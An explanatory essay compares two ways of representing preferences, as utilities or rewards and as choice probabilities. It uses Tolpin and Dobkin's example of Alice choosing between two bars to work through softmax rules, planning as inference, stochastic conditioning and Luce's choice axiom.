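# Choice probabilities or rewards: two ways to represent preferences

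## Preferences, utilities, rewards and choice probabilities

In decision theory, a preference is a comparison between options made by an agent, which can be a person, a firm, a computer program or anything else that chooses. Researchers represent preferences in two main ways. One is to give each outcome a number and describe the agent as seeking the highest number. Economists usually call this number a utility, and computer scientists use a closely related number called a reward. The other way is to record the probability that the agent picks each option. If an agent always chooses the same thing in the same circumstances, it hardly matters which representation researchers use. But when experimenters give people the same choice twice, people reverse a substantial share of their decisions, whether the trials are minutes or days apart, according to the publisher's summary of Strzalecki's *Stochastic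 Choice Theory* (2025).

Consider Alice, who goes out for a drink in a town with two bars. She goes to the first on 55% of evenings and to the second on the other 45%. The case comes from Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, where Alice also has a friend, Bob, whom she may want to meet or avoid. Even without Bob it is unclear what one may infer about her preferences. If she prefers the first bar, why does she spend almost half her evenings in the second? If she has no preference, why is the figure not 50%? (Bad luck in the sample is not the answer here. A fair coin gives 55 or more heads in 100 tosses about 18% of the time, so a real observer would need many more than 100 evenings, but Tolpin and Dobkin simply stipulate the figure.)

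A menu is the set of options an agent chooses from, here the two bars. A choice probability is the probability that the agent picks a given option from a given menu. Alice's choice probability for the first bar is 0.55 on this menu, but it might change if a third bar opened.

### From rankings to utilities

A preference relation specifies, for every pair of options, whether the agent finds one at least as good as the other. The agent is indifferent if this holds in both directions, and strictly prefers the better option if it holds in only one.

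Theorists have disagreed about what such a record describes. Economists once took utility to be an amount of pleasure and derived preferences from it. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and he took the preference ranking itself as the starting point. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces this history. According to the same encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead hold that a preference is a judgment that explains choices and is not identical with them.

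Alice is a difficult case for the behavioural definition. If preferring a bar means choosing it, she prefers the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, so she has no single ranking. A behaviourist can reply that the relevant behaviour is how often she chooses each bar over many evenings, but this comes close to treating choice probabilities as basic. On the other view, the 55% is only evidence about her judgment, and we still need to explain how her judgment produced it.

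Suppose for now that Alice has a ranking: an evening at home is worst, the second bar is better and the first bar is best. An ordinal utility function assigns numbers to these outcomes in that order. Any numbers in the right order will do, so it makes no sense to average them. For example, a pair of outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4 has a higher average than a pair with 0 and 5 (3 against 2.5). Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second pair then has the higher average, 5.

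Decision theorists use lotteries to get numbers that one can average. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. They could offer Alice a choice between the second bar for certain and a lottery that sends her to the first bar with probability *p* and otherwise leaves her at home, then look for the *p* at which she is indifferent. If it is 3/4, the second bar lies three quarters of the way up a scale from home to the first bar. It gets 0.75 if home is at 0 and the first bar at 1, or 4 if they are at 1 and 5. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which applies them to holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff.

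This procedure takes for granted that Alice values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

EU(lottery) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Why should she? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 with four conditions, or axioms, on the ranking alone.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
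- Transitivity: an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B in the agent's eyes.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose average ranks the lotteries the same way. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares utility to temperature, which is the same whether it is given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

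The theorem derives the numbers from the ranking. Some philosophers think the numbers also measure something real, such as strength of desire, while others regard them as a convenient summary of the ranking. Either way, they don't measure how often an agent chooses each option. An agent with utility 1 for the first bar and 0.75 for the second goes to the first bar every time, and so does an agent with utility 0.999 for the second. Tossing a coin would gain such an agent nothing, because the expected utility of the toss is an average of the two utilities and can't exceed the larger one. Only if the two utilities were exactly equal could Alice divide her evenings between the bars in any proportion, and then a free drink at the second bar should be enough to bring her there every night.

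Independence will matter most in the argument over randomizing, and people sometimes violate it. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves 34 tickets paying $2,400 against 33 paying $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. Within each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so under independence they should not affect the ranking, and there is no utility function whose average matches both preferences.

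### Rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error, has its own terms for these ideas. At each step the program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In the textbook definition used in a course at McGill University (2022), a policy maps each state to a probability for each available action, and the usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

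A utility thus belongs to an outcome and a reward to a step. Alice makes only one decision in an evening, so for her the two are the same. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Koyejo, equates the "utility" of choice models with the "reward" of reinforcement learning. For longer tasks, the total reward has to reflect everything the designer cares about. Computer scientists call the assumption that it always can the reward hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, we can think of whatever we mean by goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify the conditions on goals under which the hypothesis holds, rather than to affirm or refute it.

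A policy can be random. For example, "Go to the first bar with probability 0.55" is a valid policy, whether or not it could ever be the best one for Alice.

### The softmax rule

To get from utilities to frequencies other than 0% and 100%, one needs a further rule. A widely used one is the softmax rule, also known as the logit or Boltzmann rule, under which an option's choice probability is proportional to the exponential of its scaled utility. With u₁ and u₂ for the utilities of the two bars,

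P(first) = exp(βu₁) / [exp(βu₁) + exp(βu₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(u₁ − u₂))]

The factor β is the inverse temperature (the name comes from physics). As the right-hand form makes plain, only the gap between the utilities matters; add 1,000 to both and the probability stays where it was. Solving for the gap gives

β(u₁ − u₂) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing the first bar. For Alice it is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. So at β = 1, a softmax agent goes to the first bar 55% of the time if that bar is worth 0.20 more than the second, the figure Tolpin and Dobkin give.

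If the gap stays at 0.20, the agent's choices depend on β. At β = 0 the agent ignores utility and splits its evenings evenly. At β = 10 the log-odds are about 2.0, ten times as large as at β = 1, and the agent goes to the first bar 88% of the time. At β = 50 it goes to the second bar about once in 23,000 evenings. The observed choices determine only the product of β and the gap, so a frequency of 55% is just as compatible with β = 10 and a gap of 0.02 as with β = 1 and a gap of 0.20.

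The word "utility" has changed its meaning between the two literatures, which can confuse anyone who reads both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility by finding lotteries that leave the agent indifferent. Under the softmax rule, one measures it by how often the agent picks each option, and the unit now matters. As expected utilities, the two scales above represent the same preferences. But the gap between the bars is 0.25 on the first scale and 1 on the second, so the softmax rule at β = 1 gives the bar with higher utility a 56% chance of being chosen on the first scale and 73% on the second.

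The figure of 0.20 also depends on the choice of rule. Koyejo explains that the softmax formula follows if the agent always takes the option with the highest total of utility and a random term, and if the random terms are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. If the difference between the random terms has a standard normal distribution instead, Alice's 55% corresponds to a gap of about 0.13. The mathematics doesn't specify what the random term represents. Koyejo's slides describe it as unobserved factors, which could cover almost anything.

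### What might lie behind the 55%

There are at least five ways to fill in the story.

1. Error. Alice prefers the first bar and goes to the second by mistake, because she misjudges or is not paying attention. With so small a lead she must make a great many mistakes. If a mistake means picking a bar at random, she makes one on 90% of evenings, since 0.10 + 0.90/2 = 0.55.
2. Hidden information. The better band plays at the first bar on 55% of evenings. Alice knows the programme and follows the band, while an observer who does not know it sees only a frequency.
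3. Changing taste. Some evenings Alice wants company and on others she wants quiet, and she picks the bar to suit.
4. A wish to vary. Her taste is the same every evening, and part of it is that she would rather mix the two bars than commit herself to either.
5. A population of different people. "Alice" is an average over many customers, 55% of whom always go to the first bar and 45% always to the second. This is less far-fetched than it sounds. Koyejo describes choice models as tools for predicting the behaviour of a group, and notes that most machine-learning applications pool the data of different individuals.

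These are easy to confuse. Tolpin and Dobkin reject the idea that Alice is failing to choose the best bar. They write that she sometimes wants a drink with a crowd and loud music, and sometimes wants to read a book without the noise. This is a fair reply to the charge of error, but their description fits a changing taste at least as well as a stable preference for variety, and someone who believes in an underlying utility can accept a changing taste.

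The stories do differ in what would be good for Alice. Suppose the second bar closes. If her visits there were mistakes, she loses nothing and may be better off. If she was following the band or her mood, or wanted variety, she loses something, and if "Alice" is a crowd, 45% of the crowd loses. Or suppose a friend draws up a random schedule for her, with the first bar on 55% of evenings. An Alice who only wants a mixture might be content with it, but one who follows the band would be in the wrong bar on just under half of all evenings (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495), even though she would visit each bar as often as before.

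### Three positions and three questions

Tolpin and Dobkin defend the probability-first view, in which the 55% is the basic description of Alice's preference and the reward gap of 0.20 encodes it indirectly. In the reward-first view, the basic description is a ranking, expressed as utility or reward, and the 55% results from that ranking together with noise, hidden information or changing taste. In the third view, deliberate randomization, Alice has a stable ranking that places a mixture of the two bars above either bar alone, so she varies her choices on purpose.

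Which representation is right depends partly on the question. How agents choose is a descriptive question that evidence about behaviour can settle, at least in principle, while how they ought to choose is a normative question. The answers people gave to Allais's gambles are evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose, but a defender of the independence axiom can still maintain that they ought to have answered differently. How a designer should specify an artificial agent's goals is an engineering question. A designer might reasonably use rewards because they are convenient, without believing that anyone has a reward function in their head.

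Tolpin and Dobkin give one answer to all three. They hold that preferences are naturally probabilistic, that varied behaviour like Alice's is optimal, and that models of agents should therefore state preferences as probabilities. These claims need separate support, since one could accept the first and still doubt the other two. A program that books Alice's table every evening should always book the first bar if her visits to the second have been mistakes. If she follows the band, it should look up who is playing. It should choose at random, sending her to the second bar 45% of the time, only if she wants the mixture for its own sake.

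## The proposal that choice probabilities come first

Tolpin and Dobkin reach the probability-first view through a problem in which Alice and her friend Bob want to meet for a drink, but Bob has left his phone at home. When he chooses on his own, Bob goes to the first bar as often as Alice does. The problem is to decide where Alice should go. Tolpin and Dobkin think that earlier answers went wrong because they described Alice's wishes in two incompatible ways, and that correcting this makes rewards unnecessary.

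### Planning as inference

Bayesian inference starts with probabilities for something unknown, which are called the prior, and uses an observation to revise them into the posterior. For example, a doctor revises the probability of a disease after seeing a test result. In planning as inference, the unknown is the agent's own action, and the "observation" is that things turn out as the agent wishes. The posterior then gives a probability for each action.

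To do this, researchers have to turn a wish into something a program can treat as observed. They usually add a yes-or-no variable at each step, called the optimality variable, which indicates whether the action was optimal. The probability of "yes" rises exponentially with the reward, and the program conditions on "yes" at every step. Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) shows that, in a world without chance events, the course of action with the highest total reward is then the most probable, and the probability of the others falls exponentially as their total reward decreases. For example, a course of action with a total reward of 3 is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as one with a total reward of 1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), part of the attraction is that researchers can apply the many tools of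 probabilistic modelling to planning problems.

Tolpin and Dobkin like the general idea but see no clear reason for the exponential. If a rational agent always takes the best action, why should the second-best get any probability?

Conditioning directly on the goal avoids the exponential. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman took this approach in 2014, in the work that the story of the two bars comes from. Alice's program picks a bar for her with her usual probabilities, simulates Bob's choice and keeps only the runs in which they pick the same bar. If they choose independently, they meet in the first bar on 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of evenings and in the second on 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%. About 60% of their meetings are in the first bar, so the program sends Alice there with that probability.

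Tolpin and Dobkin have two complaints about this. One is that it conditions on a future meeting as if Alice already knew where Bob would be. They illustrate the problem using a simplified version of a 2018 chase model. Suppose Alice likes the bars equally and gets a reward of 1 whenever she avoids Bob. Her best policy is always to go to the second bar, which earns 0.55 on average. If the program instead conditions her choice on a single simulated choice by Bob, she goes to whichever bar he is not in and earns 1 every evening, which a real Alice could not do without knowing his choice in advance.

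They also object that the program represents Alice's taste for bars as a probability but her wish to meet Bob as a certainty, since it discards every run in which the two did not meet. Someone who cared only about meeting Bob would go to the first bar every evening, however slightly Bob preferred it, so it is unclear why Alice should go there only 60% of the time.

A worked example in Corpora Lab's *Reasoning about Reasoning* illustrates the drawback. Alice and Bob are trying to meet at one of two cafés, and Bob takes Alice's reasoning into account only one time in five. Alice goes to the more popular café 61% of the time, and they meet 51.4% of the time. If neither considered the other, they would meet 50.5% of the time. These figures imply that Bob is at the popular café about 56% of the time, so Alice would do better to always go there. This counts against the program as advice. It counts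 less against the program as a description, since people may well coordinate badly, and Corpora Lab presents such programs as attempts to explain how people reason.

### "Approximately optimal" behaviour

We could state both wishes as rewards. Let r₁ and r₂ be Alice's rewards for the two bars, let r_m be her reward for meeting Bob, and let *q* be the probability that Bob goes to the first bar. Going to the first bar is worth r₁ + q·r_m on average, and going to the second is worth r₂ + (1 − q)·r_m. The two wishes are now in the same units, but if Alice maximizes her average reward, she goes to the same bar every time. To get back to 55%, researchers apply the softmax rule to these values and call the resulting agent "approximately optimal".

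Tolpin and Dobkin find this contradictory. If Alice's behaviour is only approximately optimal, some other behaviour would be better for her. Judged by rewards, she would do best to go to the first bar every evening. But researchers didn't know Alice's rewards to begin with. They worked out the gap of 0.20 from her 55%, so it is odd to use that gap as evidence that 55% is a mistake.

Their other example is Bob, who has scrambled eggs for breakfast on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest. He has plenty of both, and cost doesn't affect his choice. A researcher who fits rewards to these figures will find that eggs have the higher reward and that Bob would do best to eat them every day. Tolpin and Dobkin expect that Bob would be less happy if he did, and conclude that his varied breakfasts are already optimal.

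The example is a good objection to inferring rewards from choice frequencies and then treating the variation as error, but it doesn't count against someone who has independent grounds for the rewards. A reward for porridge that rises after several days of eggs would also explain Bob's habits. Tolpin and Dobkin consider declaring softmax behaviour optimal in its own right, but they reject this because it would make the softmax rule a law of nature connecting our choices with hidden rewards that we can't observe in any other way.

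### Choice under clairvoyance

Alice's taste for the first bar is already a choice probability, 0.55. To put her wish to meet Bob in the same form, Tolpin and Dobkin need to decide what event the probability refers to. They can't use the probability that she meets him, because it depends on where Bob goes and what Alice knows about that.

Tolpin and Dobkin settle on a hypothetical choice. Suppose Alice knows which bar Bob is heading for and would otherwise be equally likely to visit either bar. Her wish to meet him, *m*, is the probability that she goes to Bob's bar. If *m* is 0.5, she doesn't care whether she meets him, if it is 0.9, she is keen to, and if it is 0.1, she would rather not. They call a choice made with this kind of knowledge a choice under clairvoyance, and they hold that preferences in general should be expressed in this form.

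The definition separates what Alice wants from what she believes, as expected utility theory does. But even when Alice knows where Bob is, *m* could be 0.9 for different reasons. She might stay away one evening in ten by mistake, or because she is in the mood to be alone.

### From choice probabilities to rewards

Let *p* be Alice's taste for the first bar, 0.55, and let *m* be a probability that represents her wish to meet Bob. Tolpin and Dobkin's program picks the first bar for Alice with probability *p*, then generates a location for Bob. If she has picked the first bar, it puts him there with probability *m*, and if she has picked the second, it puts him in the first with probability 1 − *m*. Alice's wishes don't affect where Bob actually goes, but Tolpin and Dobkin explain that the program generates her anticipations, since she picks a bar partly because she expects to find Bob there.

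Alice's anticipations now have to fit what she believes about Bob, which is a probability of *q* for the first bar and 1 − *q* for the second. Ordinary conditioning requires a definite value, such as "Bob is in the first bar". Tolpin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning*, had introduced a way to condition on a distribution. If *x* is the unknown and the variable *y* has distribution D, with probability D(y) for each value, they define

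P(y ~ D | x) = exp[ Σ D(y)·ln P(y | x) ]

The sum runs over the values of *y*. The result is a geometric average, the product of the probabilities P(y | x), each raised to the power D(y). For example, suppose a record lists 100 evenings in order, and Bob went to the first bar on 55 of them. If Alice has picked the first bar, the program gives this record the probability m⁵⁵(1 − m)⁴⁵. Taking the hundredth root makes the record count as one observation and gives m^0.55·(1 − m)^0.45, as in the formula.

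Alice's choice probability follows in four steps.

1. The first bar gets the weight p · m^q · (1 − m)^(1−q).
2. The second bar gets the weight (1 − p) · (1 − m)^q · m^(1−q).
3. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of the first bar, [p/(1 − p)] · [m/(1 − m)]^(2q−1).
4. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds(first bar) = ln[p/(1 − p)] + (2q − 1)·ln[m/(1 − m)]

The formula gives the right results in simple cases. If Alice has no favourite bar and knows that Bob is in the first (p = 0.5, q = 1), she goes there with probability *m*, as the definition of *m* requires. If Bob is equally likely to be in either bar, or if she doesn't care about meeting him, she follows her own taste and goes to the first bar with probability *p*.

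For an agent with rewards who follows the softmax rule at β = 1, the log-odds are (r₁ − r₂) + (2q − 1)·r_m. The two expressions are identical if

r₁ − r₂ = ln[p/(1 − p)] and r_m = ln[m/(1 − m)]

Here, rewards are the log-odds of choice probabilities. With *p* = 0.55 and *m* = 0.9, the gap between the bars is 0.20 and the reward for meeting Bob is 2.20, about eleven times as large. Tolpin and Dobkin get this result without assuming the softmax rule, but they have to count Bob's distribution as exactly one observation. If it counted as ten, the term for meeting Bob would be ten times as large, so this convention helps set the scale of the rewards, as β does in the softmax rule.

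When Bob's *q* is 0.55, Alice's log-odds are 0.20 + 0.10 × 2.20 = 0.42, so she goes to the first bar on about 60% of evenings, whereas she would go there every evening if she maximized the same rewards.

The older program also gave 60%, but the agreement is a coincidence of the numbers. When Bob's choices are close to even, the older program gives almost the same results as the new one with *m* at about 0.88. The new program improves on it by having an explicit number, *m*, for the strength of the wish to meet. As *m* approaches 1, Alice's probability of going to the first bar approaches 100%, as Tolpin and Dobkin said it should for an absolute wish to meet. The probability rises slowly, though. An Alice who would fail to join Bob only once in a million evenings if she knew where he was and had no favourite bar still goes to the first bar only 83% of the time.

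### How much depends on stochastic conditioning

The log-odds formula depends on the geometric average of the probabilities, and Tolpin and colleagues explain why they use it instead of the plain average, which might seem more natural. To apply their argument to Bob, suppose we know that he goes to the first bar 55% of the time, and we compare two hypotheses, that he picks it with probability 0.55 and that he always picks it. The plain average favours "always", by 0.55 to 0.505, even though "always" rules out his visits to the second bar. The geometric average gives "always" a weight of zero. In general, the geometric average is highest for the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the observed distribution, as judged by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

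This is a good reason to use the geometric average when estimating how Bob behaves. Whether Alice should use it to decide where to go is a separate question, and there are alternatives. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) compares the geometric average with two older rules for uncertain evidence and finds that the choice of rule can change the results greatly.

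One of these is Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which works out a conclusion for each possible value and averages them. Alice would go to the first bar 92% of the time if she knew Bob was there, and 12% of the time if she knew he was in the second. The average, weighted 55 to 45, is 56%. The other rule, virtual evidence, treats the uncertainty as if it came from an unreliable report of Bob's location. If the report favours the first bar by 55 to 45, this amounts to the plain average and gives 59%. With *m* = 1 it reproduces the older program exactly.

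Under these rules Alice's log-odds no longer have the simple form above, and r_m is not the log-odds of *m*. Stochastic conditioning seems the best of the three rules for her, because she has to decide without knowing where Bob is. Munk and colleagues recommend Jeffrey's rule when outside evidence provides the distribution of a variable, which looks like Alice's situation. But 56% is how often she would go to the first bar if somebody told her each evening where Bob was, and acting as though she knew was the error that Tolpin and Dobkin wanted to avoid. The choice of rule is still a modelling decision and does not follow from the laws of probability.

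### When both of them reason

So far Alice has treated Bob's 55% as fixed. But Bob also wants to meet her and can reason the same way. If he expects her to go to the first bar 60% of the time, he should go there more often, and then she should too. Suppose both have *p* = 0.55 and *m* = 0.9. Over successive rounds of reasoning, the probability of going to the first bar rises to 60%, 66%, 71%, 75% and 79%, approaching a limit of about 85%. Tolpin and Dobkin's simulations show the same levelling off below 100%.

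In the limit, the friends meet on about 75% of evenings (0.85² + 0.15²). Two reward maximizers with the same rewards would both go to the first bar every time and always meet. Alice and Bob would each join the other on about nine evenings in ten if they knew where the other would be, so they meet less often than either would choose, and they could meet more often by always going to the first bar. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such behaviour is optimal, even if, as a defender can reply, both also like to spend some evenings in the second bar. The breakfast example doesn't answer this objection, because Bob can have whichever breakfast he wants without guessing what anyone else will do.

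In another of Tolpin and Dobkin's runs, the friends have different tastes. Alice strongly prefers the first bar (*p* = 0.75), Bob slightly prefers the second (*p* = 0.45), and both have *m* = 0.75. With enough reasoning, both go to the first bar more often than to the second. By the formula, the probability of going to the first bar approaches about 79% for Alice and 61% for Bob.

If the two want to avoid each other, further reasoning can make things worse. Let f(q) be the probability with which Alice replies to Bob's *q*. Its slope is

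f′(q) = 2·ln[m/(1 − m)]·f(q)·[1 − f(q)]

When *m* is below 0.5, the logarithm and the slope are both negative, so the more often Bob goes to the first bar, the less often Alice does. For choices near an even split, f(1 − f) is close to 1/4, so the slope is about half of ln[m/(1 − m)]. The two can settle down only if the slope is above −1 at the point where their choices would match, because each correction is then smaller than the one before. If the slope is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

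For mild avoidance, with *m* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.55 for both, the slope is about −0.55 and the choices settle at 53%. (Tolpin and Dobkin say the limit is the original 55%, but by their own formula it is slightly lower.) For strong avoidance, with *m* = 0.05, the slope is about −1.5. The choices go from 55% to 48%, 58%, 43%, 65%, 33% and 77%, and eventually swing between about 9% and 93%. They swing instead of settling once *m* falls below about 0.12.

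Something similar happens when Bob chases Alice and she avoids him. His slope is positive and hers is negative, and whether their choices settle depends on the product of the two slopes. They settle when *m* is 0.75 for Bob and 0.25 for Alice, which makes the product about −0.3, but not when *m* is 0.9 for Bob and 0.1 for Alice, which makes it about −1.2.

Tolpin and Dobkin acknowledge that the swings could be called irrational or blamed on the algorithm, but suggest instead that rational behaviour is not stable for every combination of preferences. The algorithm seems the more likely cause. Even with strong avoidance, there is a stable pair of expectations. If each expected the other to go to the first bar 52% of the time, each would also go there 52% of the time. Alice and Bob don't find this pair because they start from other expectations and reason one step at a time.

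### Conjecture 1

From the formula for Alice, Tolpin and Dobkin move to a general claim, which they label Conjecture 1. It has three parts.

1. Preferences are naturally probabilistic, and one should express them as probabilities of choices under clairvoyance.
2. Specifying preferences through rewards is an indirect way to encode these probabilities.
3. Algorithms that maximize reward find the most probable behaviour in a distribution of optimal behaviours, and so only approximate that distribution, which is "inherently stochastic".

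The derivation proves something close to the claim about encoding. Given stochastic conditioning, *p* and *m* determine Alice's rewards up to a constant added to both bars, and a softmax agent with those rewards behaves exactly as she does. But one can also calculate *p* and *m* from the rewards, so the exact translation doesn't establish which description is basic. Tolpin and Dobkin write in their abstract that they show "rewards are derived from agent's preferences, rather than the other way around". They show only that rewards *can* be derived from choice probabilities, which doesn't support the priority implied by the word "indirect".

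The claim about maximization is also partly proved. In a softmax distribution, the option with the highest expected reward is the most probable, so a reward maximizer picks the most probable option. But calling this an approximation assumes that the whole distribution is optimal. Someone who thinks the best bar is the right answer will say that the maximizer has found it and that the distribution is the approximation.

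The derivation doesn't prove that preferences are naturally probabilistic, because it treats Alice's *p* and *m* as probabilities from the outset. The support for this claim comes from the examples of the breakfast and the two moods in which Alice goes out, where varied behaviour seems sensible. These examples make it plausible that some good behaviour varies, but they don't show that preferences are probabilistic "in general" or rule out other explanations of Alice's 55%, such as changing taste.

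Games and trade are an obvious difficulty, because there the rewards come first. A trader wants more money, and nobody has to infer that from how often she takes it. Tolpin and Dobkin answer that people invented these rewards because they find probabilistic preferences hard to grasp, and that such cases are "edge cases". They offer no evidence that the rewards arose this way. Even if they did, a trader who now wants to maximize profit would have a preference that rewards describe directly.

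Tolpin and Dobkin also sketch how their approach would extend to longer tasks. The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function. They replace the reward function with a distribution over the states that the agent would like to reach next. Planning then means computing the whole posterior distribution of actions, and learning someone's preferences means inferring the desired distribution from what the person does. In a small test of such learning, they compared what Alice should infer from seeing Bob in the first bar three times in a row with what she should infer from three visits to the second. In 96 of 100 sampled comparisons, the inferred wish to meet her was stronger after the visits to the first bar.

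### The sailing experiment

Tolpin and Dobkin tested the method on a single agent using a standard planning problem, in which a boat crosses a square lake from corner to corner while the wind shifts at random. A step costs 1 with the wind behind the boat and up to 4 against the wind, and changing tack costs a further 4. They treated the boat as Alice and the wind as an indifferent Bob. They read each cost as the negative logarithm of a choice probability and inferred a policy with one adjustable number, which sets how strongly the boat favours moves towards the goal.

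| Lake size | Inferred policy | Always heading for the goal | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 105 | 107 | 103 |
| 50 | 209 | 215 | 206 |
| 100 | 413 | 430 | 406 |

The figures are average travel costs. The inferred policy costs 1.5% to 2% more than the optimal one and does better than always heading for the goal. So the method works on an ordinary planning problem, at least with a policy this simple. But the experiment doesn't test the conjecture, because the problem came with its costs already stated and Tolpin and Dobkin converted them into probabilities, the reverse of the order they recommend. They also judged the result by expected cost, which makes the cost-minimizing policy the best by definition.

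### Tolpin's later formulation

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, again treats planning as Bayesian inference, but he begins with rewards. The unknown is now a complete deterministic policy, which assigns one action to every state. Each policy π has an expected return J(π), its expected total reward. Tolpin gives each policy a probability proportional to the exponential of this return:

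P(π) ∝ exp[J(π)]

The probability of an action in a given state is then the total probability of the policies that prescribe it. Tolpin calls the result the "optimal stochastic policy under preference uncertainty".

If Alice makes a single decision, she has two deterministic policies, "first bar" and "second bar". If their expected returns differ by 0.20, the first gets a probability of 55%, as before. In 2021 this figure was the preference itself, and the optimal behaviour was to vary, but in 2026 it is the probability that "first bar" is the preferred policy. Behaviour now varies because the model leaves it uncertain which deterministic policy is preferred. Tolpin writes that he does not treat the policy as intrinsically stochastic, and points out that for the problems he considers, some deterministic policy always achieves the highest expected return. He also works through examples in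 which his method and other forms of planning as inference give different probabilities.

Tolpin keeps some of the earlier view. He still recommends acting on the whole distribution instead of always taking the most probable option, and still treats the size of a reward difference as a measure of strength of preference. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes nothing under ordinary maximization, but in his model it concentrates the probability on the best policies. When he did this for the card game blackjack, the average return rose from −0.19 to −0.12, compared with −0.06 for the optimal policy.

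The two papers differ, though, on what is basic. Conjecture 1 derives rewards from choice probabilities, while the later model derives choice probabilities from expected return, as the reward-first view does. The later paper doesn't cite the 2021 paper, and its model doesn't refute the conjecture, since one can build a model on rewards without holding that they are basic. The difference would matter to someone trying to learn what Alice wants. If her 55% expresses uncertainty about which bar she prefers, better information about her should move it towards 0% or 100%. In the 2021 paper's fable, an oracle could announce that her preference is 55%, and there would be nothing further to find out.

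## Other theories that start from probabilities

Psychologists and economists derived scales of value from choice probabilities in the late 1950s, before Tolpin and Dobkin did, and worked out which patterns of choice allow such a scale. Later theories in psychology and neuroscience also use probabilities where economists would use utilities, though some of these are not choice probabilities.

Early work began with the problem that people don't always repeat their choices. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, listed five ways a theorist could respond. One is to treat the variation as error. Another is to conclude that the researcher described the options wrongly, since a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes may not be the same thing. A third is to call anyone who switches indifferent, but then people would probably be indifferent between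 almost everything. A fourth, which some experimenters had used, is to count a subject as indifferent only if he chooses each option half the time, while leaving the axioms of utility theory unchanged. Davidson and Marschak chose the fifth and put choice probabilities into the axioms themselves.

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the best-known axiom of this kind in 1959. Let P(a, S) be the probability that an agent picks option *a* from menu S, and let P(R, S) be the probability that the choice from S falls somewhere in a smaller set R. For any *a* in R, Luce's choice axiom is

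P(a, S) = P(R, S) · P(a, R)

The agent chooses as if it first settled on part of the menu and then chose within that part as it would if nothing else were available. Suppose a third bar opens and Alice spends 20% of her evenings there. The other 80% should still divide 55 to 45 between the old bars, which gives 44% for the first bar and 36% for the second.

If every option has some chance of being chosen, a scale of value follows in a few steps.

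1. Let X be the set of all the options, and let v(a) be the probability of picking *a* from X.
2. By the axiom, v(a) = P(S, X) · P(a, S) for any menu S that contains *a*.
3. P(S, X) is the probability of picking something in S, which is the sum of v(b) over all the options *b* in S.
4. Dividing by this sum gives

P(a, S) = v(a) / Σ v(b)

So choice probabilities are proportional to v on every menu. The ratio of the probabilities of a and b is v(a)/v(b) whatever else is available, a property known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If we define u(a) as ln v(a), the formula becomes the softmax rule with β = 1. Alice's v is 0.44 for the first bar and 0.36 for the second, and the difference between their logarithms is 0.20, as before.

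Tolpin and Dobkin recommend this order of derivation, and Luce used it without stochastic conditioning or the assumption that the chooser is meeting a friend. But the axiom doesn't require the logarithm. The scale v already represents the probabilities completely, and taking logarithms only turns its ratios into differences. The axiom also doesn't imply that Alice would value a lottery over bars at the average of their u's, so ln v is not yet a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

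The axiom also can't be tested with only two options, because any split between two bars fits some v. With three bars, it predicts how Alice will choose when one of them is closed. If she divides her evenings 44, 36 and 20, she should choose the first bar over the third 69% of the time when the second is closed (44/64), and the second over the third 64% of the time when the first is closed (36/56).

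Real data rarely cover every menu. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* gives an exact test that works for any collection of menus, even if some options have zero probability. The test uses cycles of options in which each neighbouring pair appears together on some menu. Data fit Luce's rule if and only if the product of the choice frequencies around every such cycle is the same in both directions. Suppose Alice chooses the first bar over the second by 44 to 36 when three bars are open. When only the second and a fourth are open, she picks the second 60% of the time. Her choices then fit Luce's rule only if she chooses the first bar over the fourth about 65% of the time.

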